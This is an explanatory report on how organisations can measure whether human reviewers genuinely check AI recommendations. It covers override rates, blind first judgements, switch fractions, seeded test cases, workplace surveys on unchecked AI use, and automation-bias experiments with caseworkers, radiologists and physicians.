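Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate "is not reviewing". That is a fair suspicion when the caseload is large, but a small caseload may contain no errors to override. With an error rate of 1%, a caseworker who sees 50 recommendations has about a 60% chance of meeting no errors, while one who sees 500 has less than a 1% chance. A caseworker may also review diligently but add no protection because the errors aren't visible, for example when the software used a wrong income figure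 from another department and the file shows the same figure.

Finding the error rate takes an audit of accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because checking only the overrides would leave out the errors that staff accepted. The northern office could recheck all 200 overrides and a random 392 of the 9,800 acceptances, which is one in 25. Suppose the auditors find that 75 overrides corrected a real error and that 17 of the sampled acceptances were wrong. Each of those 17 represents 25 acceptances, so the estimate is 425 missed errors and 500 errors in total. A different random sample could easily have contained 11 or 27 errors, so the number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 270 to 670.

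*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting. One of its measures divides the errors that escape an audit by all of the model's errors, and a less strict one divides them by all cases. The choice of denominator makes a large difference in the northern office, where the 425 missed errors are 85% of all errors but 4.25% of all cases. A manager could truthfully quote either figure, but only the 85% measures how well reviewers catch mistakes.

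The audit also gives the override accuracy, the share of overrides that were right. Only 75 of the 200 overrides were right, or 37.5%, so caseworkers turned 125 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. *Adoption Telemetry* presents override rate and override accuracy together as core indicators of whether people trust a system to the right extent.

Some decisions can't be checked against an outcome. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. An auditor can still check whether the refusal followed the bank's rules, but the resulting error rate will only measure how often refusals broke those rules.

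### Blind first judgements and the switch fraction

In a blind first judgement, the caseworker reads the file and records a decision before seeing the software's answer. The caseworker then makes the final decision, either keeping or changing the first one.

This yields two numbers. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which the first judgement differs from the AI. The switch fraction is the share of those disagreements in which the reviewer then adopts the AI's answer. If people who agree with the AI at first do not change their minds, the following relation holds:

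Override rate = disagreement rate × (1 − switch fraction)

Very different offices can therefore have the same override rate. Suppose the agency's northern and southern offices both have a rate of 2%, and the agency runs a blind sample of 500 cases in them.

| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the blind sample | 500 | 500 |
| First judgement differs from the AI | 100 (20%) | 10 (2%) |
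| Reviewer keeps the first judgement | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewer switches to the AI's answer | 90 | 0 |
| Switch fraction | 90% | 0% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of all cases that the AI's answer changed | 18% | 0% |

In the southern office, caseworkers almost always reach the same answer as the software on their own, and when they disagree with it, they keep their own view. The high agreement in that office is therefore not evidence of deference. In the northern office, the software's answer replaced the caseworker's in 90 of 500 cases, and the caseworkers' formal power to override it changed the outcome in only 10.

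The last row is needed because a high switch fraction does not always mean that the software changed many decisions. If an office disagreed with its software in two cases out of 500 and switched in both, its switch fraction would be 100%, but the software would have changed only 0.4% of its decisions. The fraction is also uncertain when it is based on few disagreements. The southern office's 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true switch fraction of up to about 30%. The northern office's 90 out of 100 is compatible with roughly 83% to 94%, so the two offices clearly differ.

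It does not follow that the northern caseworkers made bad decisions. Suppose an independent panel, which does not see anyone's answers, establishes the correct outcome for all 500 cases. The software was wrong in 25 of them. Caseworkers' first judgements were right in 20 of those 25, but they kept only 4 of the 20 after seeing the recommendation. In the other 80 disagreements, the software was right, and caseworkers switched in 74. The results would be:

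| How the office decides | Wrong decisions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers' first judgements alone | 85 (17%) |
| The software alone | 25 (5%) |
| Caseworkers after seeing the recommendation | 27 (5.4%) |
| Caseworkers who switched only when the software was right | 5 (1%) |

Deferring to the software reduced the reviewers' mistakes by more than two thirds, so deference is not proof of error. But it also led them to abandon 16 correct judgements, and their final decisions were slightly worse than the software's recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the term "synergy" for people and AI doing better together than either does alone. The northern office had the knowledge to achieve synergy but did not, and neither the override rate nor the switch fraction could have shown this without the panel.

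Blind judgements have practical problems. At ten minutes each, 500 judgements take 83 staff hours. The caseworker must see only the original file, because a summary or a highlighted income figure from the software would already influence the judgement. People may also take less care over a first judgement that they can revise, which would inflate both disagreement and switching, or they may take more care because they know someone is recording it. Comparing the override rate in the blind sample with the rate in ordinary work is an easy partial check for that second effect. If it is 2% in one and 6% in the other, the blind step has changed how people decide.

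Caseworkers in the southern office may have learned to reproduce the software's answers after seeing them for years. Their first judgements would then agree with the software and they would rarely switch, even though the software had shaped their judgement. A new recruit or a caseworker from an agency without the software might disagree with it much more often.

Ghanem proposes two simple routine checks, which are the proportion of decisions with a judgement recorded in advance and the disagreement rate. He predicts that reviewers who see the machine's verdict first will be more likely to miss the same cases as the machine. He states this as a hypothesis that would fail if the order made no measurable difference.

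### Seeded cases

A seeded case has a recommendation known to be wrong. The agency puts it into the normal queue and sees whether the caseworker rejects it. The catch rate is the share of reviewed seeded cases that caseworkers reject.

Suppose the northern office's caseworkers review 200 seeded cases and catch 30, a catch rate of 15%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n the number of cases, which gives roughly 10% to 20%. If they caught 3 of only 20 seeded cases, the same 15% rate would have an interval of about 5% to 36%, using a method suited to small samples. The smaller test could not distinguish an office that misses nearly everything from one that catches a third of the errors.

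A catch rate means little without the rate at which reviewers reject correct cases. If caseworkers rejected 15% of wrong recommendations and 15% of correct ones, their rejections would be unrelated to whether a recommendation was wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both rates. Experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 10% of the correct assessments.

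Researchers often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"), which equals z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the *EduPanel* experts, d′ is about 1.1. Suppose the northern caseworkers rejected 3 of 200 correct control cases, or 1.5%. Their d′ would also be about 1.1, although they caught only 15% of the errors. They would be about as good as the experts at telling right from wrong recommendations, but would need far stronger evidence before rejecting one. Training them to spot errors might then achieve less than finding out why they are so reluctant to reject recommendations.

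A reviewer may also catch a wrong recommendation for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers, records a "right-reason hit" only when the reviewer names the criterion that the recommendation broke. The same rule would work for people. It would not count a caseworker who rejects a seeded refusal because of a typing error in the letter but misses that the software misread the applicant's income.

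Reviewers can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel*, experts could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's, and they did so about as often when its output was correct (17% of ratings) as when it contained a planted error (21%). They often disagreed with a planted error but left their own rating unchanged. The equivalent in an office would be a caseworker who doubts a recommendation but lets it through. A test should therefore record both whether the reviewer noticed the problem and the office's final decision.

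The choice of planted errors can determine the result. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and only 8% in another. If the agency plants obvious mistakes, such as a pensioner recorded as aged nine, it will overestimate the catch rate. To check for this, Ghanem divides the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on planted errors, and calls the ratio ρ (rho). A ratio of 1 means that the planted errors were about as hard to catch as the real ones. If caseworkers missed 40% of planted errors but 80% of the software's own, ρ would be 2, and the seeded test would make the review look much better than it is. In the northern office, the audit and the seeded test both give a miss rate of 85%, so ρ is 1.

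Reviewers' behaviour changes when they know or suspect that somebody is testing them. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results for their first three solutions. Practice probably accounts for part of the increase. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is fragile because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that a reviewer who has just caught an error is more alert for a short time. If so, placing seeded cases close together would overstate how well people review on an ordinary day.

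Secrecy reduces this problem but can damage trust if staff discover it. A reasonable compromise is to tell caseworkers that the queue contains test cases without saying which or when. Ghanem would also keep the test set confidential and replace it regularly so that nobody can learn it. A seeded refusal must never reach a real applicant, so the software that sends the letters has to recognise and hold it. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' use of personal data, recommends planting anomalies regularly only where they do not harm operators' performance or affect individuals, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

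### Decisions with and without the system

The agency could also randomly assign some applications to caseworkers who see the software's recommendation and others to caseworkers who do not, then compare the outcomes. If 30% of applicants are refused in the first group and 22% in the second, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the software has made the office stricter. The blind sample cannot show this as directly, because each caseworker in it eventually sees the recommendation.

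Shahid and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement called shadow mode. The software stores its recommendations without sending them to anyone, so the agency can compare them with what people decide alone. This works best before the software goes live. After a few years of use, switching it off for a month would show how caseworkers decide without it now, which may differ from how they decided before it arrived.

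Two groups of caseworkers might both refuse 30% of applicants but refuse different people. If the software learned from the office's past decisions, the groups may also have similar refusal rates whether or not caseworkers follow it. Comparing decisions on the same cases, or at least on the same kinds of applicant, reveals more than comparing overall refusal rates.

Without random assignment, the comparison is weaker. An office that gives difficult cases to its experienced staff and lets its other staff use the software would find big differences that had nothing to do with the software. The RisCanvi trial avoided some of this problem by choosing prisoners at random, but the figures the authorities reported don't show how often the score changed a validator's mind.

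The EDPS checklist includes a test for individual operators, who periodically make decisions without the system's support. Ghanem suggests measuring the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch when working unaided. If a caseworker catches 60% of errors alone and 15% after seeing a recommendation, the problem is unlikely to be a lack of knowledge. If the rate is 15% both times, the agency has assigned the check to someone who cannot do it.

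### Setting the results beside the inventory

Adding the measured results to the inventory shows where formal and actual authority differ. The four entries below are from the same invented agency.

| Decision | Declared mode | Observed pattern | Gap | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse a heating grant, northern office | Recommend | 2% overridden; switch fraction 90%; 15% of seeded errors caught | Close to automate mode | Ask caseworkers why they drop their first judgement; meanwhile, have a second caseworker decide a sample of refusals without seeing the recommendation |
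| Approve or refuse a heating grant, southern office | Recommend | 2% overridden; 10 disagreements, none switched | None found yet | Run seeded cases and a larger blind sample |
| Uphold or dismiss a complaint after reading an AI summary | Assist | Staff open the original letter in one case in ten; most planted errors in summaries reach the decision | The summary settles many complaints | Change the declared mode, and test again with the letter and summary side by side |
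| Choose which grants to check for fraud | Recommend | Investigators choose cases before opening the risk score; their choices are the same when it is off | The score has formal standing but little influence | Ask investigators why, then improve the score or withdraw it |

The complaints row shows why some measures do not apply everywhere. A summary contains no recommendation to override, so it has no override rate. The agency instead has to plant errors in the summary and check whether they affect the decision.

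The agency must also decide how large a gap is acceptable, and should do so before seeing the results. A switch fraction of 90% might be fine for sorting post but alarming for refusing a grant. There is no agreed standard. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications, found that researchers shared no metrics and had argued for most mechanisms without measuring them.

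Official guidance has begun to include some of these measures. The EDPS checklist covers whether an organisation has indicators such as error-detection rate and override frequency, records and analyses every override, and measures operators' reaction times. It also suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, sampled across different kinds of outcome. It is a self-assessment tool and includes no results from institutions that have used it. The switch fraction is not on the list, so an organisation could meet the override-frequency item without ever measuring it.

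Gaube and colleagues offer a template that can be used alongside an inventory. For each layer of oversight, it records who monitors the system, what signals they receive, and when and how they can intervene. When the researchers applied it to a hiring example, they found that two people with formal oversight roles might each leave the responsibility to the other. They define effective oversight by how much it reduces harm, so a good catch rate would be only part of the evidence.

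The UK's ICO has come closest among regulators to comparing declared with observed authority. In March 2026 it reported on its work with more than 30 employers that use automated tools in recruitment, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations*. Many employers described the tools as decision support. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* says the regulator's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement, so tools declared to assist or recommend were in practice automating the decisions.

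This is better evidence than an employer's own description, because someone outside the company compared it with the practice. It is still a regulator's judgement about a few dozen employers, and it gives no switch fraction or catch rate that other organisations could compare with their own. The seeded tests with published results, *EduPanel* and the programming study, took place in research settings with people whose jobs did not depend on the outcome.

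Small organisations may also have too few cases to measure the switch fraction precisely. A council that decides 40 grants a month would need a year to collect 480 blind judgements. If its staff disagreed with the software in one case in twenty, the year would produce about 24 disagreements. If the switch fraction measured from those 24 cases were 50%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and by then the supplier might have replaced the software. Several councils that use the same product could pool their results if they recorded the software version and ran the test in the same way.

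## What surveys say about unchecked acceptance

Surveys can cover far more workplaces than blind samples or seeded tests because they don't need an employer's cooperation, only people willing to answer questions about their own work. Their estimates of how often people use AI output without checking it vary widely.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne ran one of the largest surveys on this subject, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, they surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about two thirds of whom had jobs. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the research, and the team says it worked independently. Among employees who use AI, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it. In the same group,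 57% had used AI in ways that were not transparent, such as not revealing that they had used it or presenting its output as their own.

### Ever or usually

The 66% are employees who have used AI output without evaluating it, though not necessarily as a habit. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* says that they "have used" it this way. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* says less carefully that many employees "rely on" output without evaluating it, which suggests a habit.

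Gillespie and colleagues asked, "At your work, how often have you…", and listed behaviours that included relying on AI output without evaluating the information. For that behaviour, 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. The 66% figure counts everyone who did not answer "never". Their chart combines the top three answers, so it does not show how many people do this often.

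The 66% includes people who rarely skip a check, such as someone who has used AI for 500 tasks and skipped the check on ten. That person could truthfully say that they usually check. When the survey asked how often employees verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, only about one in twenty said never. It seems that most people have skipped a check at some point and very few always skip it, with a wide range in between.

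The 56% who reported mistakes include 25% who answered "rarely". The figure leaves out people whose mistakes nobody noticed, so it is a poor measure of how much work contains mistakes.

### Asking people whether they check

Several later surveys asked about checking more directly. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the pollster Opinium asked workers how often they "check or verify the output before using it", and gave checking original sources as an example. Companies paid for most of the others. Resume Now, which published the *AI Oversight Gap Report*, sells a tool for writing CVs, and Connext Global, which published its survey in 2026, supplies remote staff. O'Reilly, the training company that published *Employee AI Use Is Moving Faster Than Training and Governance* (2026), commissioned a poll whose main figures appear in TechRadar's *This is a training and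 trust problem, not an AI problem*. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) covers the general public.

| Survey | Who answered | What they described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | 837 UK workers who use AI; Opinium, 16–22 April 2026 | How often they check output before using it | 20% always, 24% usually, 31% sometimes, 15% rarely, 10% never |
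| Resume Now | 1,012 employed US adults; Pollfish, December 2025 | How they review output before using it | 40% every time, 25% most of the time, 17% only when something seems off, 18% usually trust it as it is |
| O'Reilly | 2,000 UK workers; Censuswide, published October 2026 | Whether they verify an AI answer before proceeding | 24% verify |
| Connext Global | 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work; Pollfish, January 2026 | How often AI needs attention | 28% almost every time, 54% sometimes, 4% say it can usually run without much |
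| Washington AI Network | More than 1,500 US adults; published June 2026 | Whether they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere | About 25% had |

Connext Global asked people how often AI needs attention, and someone can believe that it needs attention without giving it any. SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight*, which carries the company's press release, adds the first two answers together and cites the total, 82%, as evidence that "ongoing monitoring is the norm". That does not mean that 82% of workers monitor every output. Most of the 82% said "sometimes", and when Connext asked about follow-up work, 34% mentioned review or approval.

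The King's and Resume Now figures are easier to compare. In the British survey, 44% usually or always check, against 65% in the American one. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since looking up original sources takes more effort than "reviewing" a draft, which could mean reading it once.

Resume Now's headline finding is that 35% of workers "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output. This combines the 18% who usually trust the output with the 17% who review it only when something seems off. Someone in the second group might check the source whenever a number looks odd, which could be quite often.

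It is also unclear who answered the question about reviewing. In the same survey, only 40% of respondents said they had used AI tools for work, but 52% said AI played some role in their working week, perhaps because some did not count AI features built into ordinary software as tools. If everyone answered the question, many were describing what they imagined they would do. If only the 40% answered it, the 35% refers to about 400 people and amounts to 14% of workers.

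O'Reilly's 24% looks alarming next to the other surveys, but it is close to the 20% in the King's survey who always check, and it may also count only people who always verify. The remaining 76% would then include many who usually verify, and the two British surveys would roughly agree. This is a guess, because TechRadar's article does not give the question or the answer options. The full set of answers would show whether it is right.

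The Washington AI Network asked people about a single week, which they can recall more accurately than they can estimate what they "usually" do. A quarter of adults had acted on an unchecked answer from a chatbot. Since a third of Americans have never used one, according to the same survey, that quarter is more than a third of those who have. Many of the answers were probably about health or money rather than work.

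### Who pays and who answers

A sponsor can influence the result without inventing anything, by choosing which answers to combine and which to put in the headline. Resume Now could just as accurately have reported that two thirds of workers review AI output at least most of the time, but that would probably have attracted less press coverage.

Censuswide ran polls for two companies that drew opposite conclusions. O'Reilly's poll suggests that people check too little, and Alexia Pedersen, a senior executive there, recommends training and better verification habits. In Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster*, the AI company UnlikelyAI uses a poll of 1,000 business decision-makers to argue that large UK businesses may be losing £29 billion a year because employees spend so long checking and redoing AI work. Both could be partly right, since the samples differ and some employees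 can spend hours checking work that others accept unread, but each company sells products that might solve the problem it reports.

KPMG also has a commercial interest, as it advises clients on trustworthy AI. Its survey is easier to trust because the university published the question and enough of the answers to show what the 66% means. The survey also gives little support to the idea that training alone would solve the problem. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after accounting for how often they use AI. They were also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%). Training may make people both more confident and more careful, or it may help them recognise and admit their lapses. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and the differences explained only about 3% of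 the variation in each case.

Nearly all these surveys use online panels of people who have signed up to answer questions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes its method unusually openly. Researchers questioned 5,154 US adults in July 2026 using a "nonprobability sample", meaning one not drawn at random from the population. They set quotas for characteristics such as age and region, then reweighted the answers to match the country. This corrects for the characteristics they measured, but not for others, such as a liking for new software.

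Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to national figures for age, gender and region. Half of the respondents had a university education, well above the true share in many of the 47 countries, and university-educated employees are more likely to use AI at work. The global figures may therefore describe office workers better than they describe everyone else.

A company's choice of sample can cause a bigger distortion. For *AI in the Workforce* (2026), the recruiter La Fosse had Censuswide survey 2,020 people in UK technology jobs in December 2025. Of these, 27% were C-suite executives and only 2%, or about 40 people, were entry-level staff. La Fosse reports that 93% of the C-suite executives said AI-informed decisions had been made using inaccurate data. The question was whether this had ever happened anywhere in the company, so one such decision would be enough for a yes.

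### Judging one's own checking

People tend to think better of their own habits than of other people's. King's College London asked half of its sample whether AI tools were making people worse at thinking for themselves, and 60% said yes. The other half answered the same question about themselves, and 27% said yes. Part of the gap is due to the 18% of the second group who said they did not use AI, but excluding them raises the share only to about 33%.

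If the same tendency affects answers about checking, the surveys understate how much output people accept unchecked. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about their own figures, even though respondents were anonymous. People may also count a glance as a check. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a survey can rank workers by how careful they say they are.

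### Use that managers do not see

Surveys are more useful than inventories for learning about undeclared AI, because staff may admit in an anonymous questionnaire what they would not tell an inventory team. The estimates still vary with the definition. The 57% in the Melbourne study covers people who avoided revealing their AI use or presented AI content as their own. The university's press release says that 57% "hide their use of AI and present AI-generated work as their own", which sounds as if each person did both. Some of this is harmless, since hardly anyone would mention that software had reworded an email.

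Resume Now found that 15% of employed Americans had used AI tools for work without telling their manager, which is more than a third of the 40% who had used such tools at all. In an Ipsos poll of more than 1,500 British workers for The Guardian's *UK workers wary of AI despite Starmer’s push to increase uptake*, 33% said they did not discuss their use of AI with bosses or other senior colleagues. HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’* describes this as hiding, although people may never have raised the subject. About a quarter did fear that colleagues would question their ability.

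Managers seem more confident than this evidence warrants. In the King's survey, 88% of 506 senior decision-makers in UK businesses said they were confident they understood how their employees use AI. Yet 42% of workers said their employer had given no clear guidance on whether to use it. The two groups were sampled separately, so their answers may describe different companies.

Banning AI may not stop employees from misusing it. Gillespie and colleagues found that behaviour such as uploading company data to public tools was more common where employees reported a ban on generative AI (67%) than where there was no policy (33%). The gap partly reflects how the researchers defined the behaviour, because one item was using AI in ways that break company policy, which is hard to do without a policy and happens whenever someone uses a banned tool. Some employers may also have introduced the ban because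 staff were already uploading data.

### Drafts and decisions

The survey questions about checking all cover AI output in general, and most of that output is not a decision. Among workers in the King's survey who use AI, 29% had used it to gather and summarise information and 28% to write or edit text, but only 18% had used it to support planning or decision-making and 8% to manage people. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* similarly reports summarising, research and editing as the main uses. The surveys would count both an unread paragraph in a newsletter and an unread reason for refusing a grant as unchecked output. If a summary in effect settles a complaint, they would record only summarising.

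Resume Builder, another company that helps people write CVs, surveyed 1,342 US managers through Pollfish in June 2025 for *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. About six in ten said they used AI to make decisions about the people who report to them. Of these, 5% said they let AI make decisions without human input all the time, 16% said often and 24% sometimes. Those who answered "all the time" or "often" make up about 13% of all the managers surveyed.

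These figures come closer than any other survey results to showing managers handing over authority, but it is unclear what they handed over. The managers' uses of AI included training materials (97%) and development plans (94%) as well as promotions (77%) and dismissals (64%). A manager who lets AI choose a training module without human input could truthfully answer "often" and still decide every dismissal personally. The most popular tool was ChatGPT, which cannot dismiss anyone, so the manager must type the question, read the answer and act on it. This is recommend mode with very high acceptance, even if the respondent describes it differently. Nearly all the managers also said they were willing to step in if they disagreed, but they would first need to form their own view.

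A Resume Builder heading says that one in four managers have replaced a direct report with AI, but its own figures seem to imply a smaller share. It reports that 46% had to assess whether AI could replace a position and that 43% then went ahead with the replacement. If the 43% applies to everyone who made an assessment, about one in five managers replaced someone. If it applies only to those who concluded that AI could do the job, the share is about one in nine.

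A later survey by Resume Now seems to contradict these findings. In *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026), only 3% of more than 1,000 US workers said they turn first to AI when making a work decision, and 7% said they rely on it most when the stakes are high and time is short. If a colleague and an AI gave conflicting answers, 72% said they would follow the colleague.

The two surveys are compatible because managers who use AI to manage staff are a small and unusual part of the workforce. The surveys also measure different things. The source a person turns to first need not be the one that determines the outcome. The caseworkers in the invented northern office could truthfully say that they start with their own judgement, although they usually drop it when the software disagrees. In many formal systems, reviewers also cannot choose what to consult first, because the recommendation is already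 on the screen when they open the file. A preference for colleagues is also hypothetical, and laboratory experiments on wrong advice better show what people do with a recommendation in front of them.

Gillespie and colleagues asked people which division of control between humans and AI was most acceptable for managerial decisions such as hiring and pay rises. About 45% chose three quarters human and one quarter AI, and 29% chose an equal split. Only 12% wanted AI to have the larger share or full control. Staff who accept nearly every AI recommendation may therefore be giving the system more influence than they want it to have.

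The surveys give organisations that require a person to approve AI recommendations good reason not to assume that the person always checks them. In the King's survey, a quarter of workers who use AI rarely or never check its output, and the true share is higher if people overstate how often they check. The surveys do not show how often reviewers check a particular kind of decision, whether they accept recommendations out of agreement or deference, or whether their checks catch errors. None of them provides an override rate or a switch fraction.

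The surveys also provide little evidence about systems like VioGén. In the Melbourne study, 73% of employees who use AI used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and only 18% used systems developed or customised for their organisation. A police officer who completes a risk form might not think of it as using AI, and so might answer no to the first question.

An employer could learn more by asking its own reviewers about specific decisions that are recent enough to remember. For example, it could ask, "Of the last ten refusals you confirmed, in how many did you open the applicant's file?" An outside researcher should collect the answers, so that nobody has to admit to a manager that they skipped the file. The employer could then compare the answers with its logs. If reviewers say they opened eight files in ten and the logs show two, the difference would suggest how far to trust their other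 answers.

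## Why people follow a wrong recommendation

Surveys suggest that many people use AI output without checking it, but they do not explain why someone who looks at a wrong recommendation still accepts it. Psychologists first studied this question in aviation. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it.

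*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment in which participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid made errors of commission, meaning that they followed its wrong recommendations, even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always accurate. They also made errors of omission, meaning that they missed events the aid had failed to announce, and they did worse on the monitoring task than people who had no aid.

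A police officer who confirms VioGén's "low" risk rating although the interview notes record a death threat makes an error of commission. A tax inspector who never opens a fraudulent return because the software did not select it makes an error of omission. Omissions are harder to measure, since there is no recommendation to override and the case may never reach a reviewer. The recent experiments with AI mostly concern errors of commission.

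### How a good record discourages checking

People become complacent when they rely on a system so heavily that they stop monitoring it closely. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate their attention. People with a queue to clear will tend to look hardest where they expect to find a problem.

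People who check a system that is usually right find few errors. Suppose a grants agency's software is wrong in 5% of cases. A caseworker who checks every file in full will find about one error in 20 checks. Skipping a check also seems harmless, because 95% of the unchecked recommendations are right and the caseworker may never hear about the rest. A wrongly refused applicant, for example, might give up rather than appeal. Caseworkers can therefore learn not to check even if nobody encourages them to, and they learn this faster when the software is more accurate.

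Caseworkers may check recommendations less carefully as a system becomes more accurate, which can weaken the review without making outcomes worse overall. If the system's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, and the share of errors that caseworkers caught fell from 60% to 15%, the number of missed errors would still drop from 200 to 85 in every 10,000 cases.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that began by building up this kind of trust. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

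These drops overstate the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because they also include the lost benefit of a correct one. All the readers saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much this order contributed.

### Reasoning puzzles with a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use a chatbot that is often wrong. Each question had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

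In the first experiment, run in a university laboratory, 238 people could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) and 121 could not. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half of the questions and a tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong.

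When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot changed someone's answer, because people consulted it on only about half of the questions. Some would also have given the same tempting wrong answer without it, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong.

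The fall in accuracy gives a better estimate of how often wrong answers misled people. Access to a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. If this affected only the people who consulted the chatbot, and they were as able as everyone else, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. On those assumptions, roughly six in ten of the consulters who would have been right alone answered wrongly. The true share may be higher, because people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less.

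Consulting it also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, which means using a tool while continuing to reason. Across their three experiments, 73% of cases counted as surrender when someone consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. But they based this classification on the person's final answer, so it includes anyone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

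### Giving up "I don't know"

A reviewer can often do something besides accept or reject a recommendation, such as ask for more information or refer the case upwards. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on a similar option, declining to answer, with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

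In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the later experiments, participants without a financial incentive answered 27.5% of questions correctly when they had no AI and 9.2% when they had it. Since people with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out.

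The researchers selected questions on which this AI failed, so the 9.2% figure reflects how people behave when the advice is bad, and is weak evidence of how harmful AI advice usually is. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, according to IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro. He said that the behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only part of the way towards a human adviser's opinion.

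Showing the AI's advice automatically, which is closer to how a reviewer works in recommend mode, had much the same effect as letting people request it. In the last experiment, participants without incentives declined to answer 1% of questions when the AI's answer appeared automatically and 35% when there was no AI.

### Physicians and recruiters

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question before seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They could then change their own answer.

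The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 (35%). The other six harmful changes came when CORA was right. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician switched to the right answer in 110 (64%). Across these two groups, physicians switched in 58% of decisions, but this figure leaves out cases in which the physician and CORA gave different wrong answers.

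Their counts also make it possible to work out how other ways of deciding would have performed on the same questions.

| How the answer is decided | Right answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physicians' first judgements alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
| CORA alone | 644 (87.5%) |
| Physicians who switched only when CORA was right | 692 (94.0%) |

The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but worse than if they had always followed it. They knew enough to do better than CORA, but lost part of that advantage by switching when they should not have.

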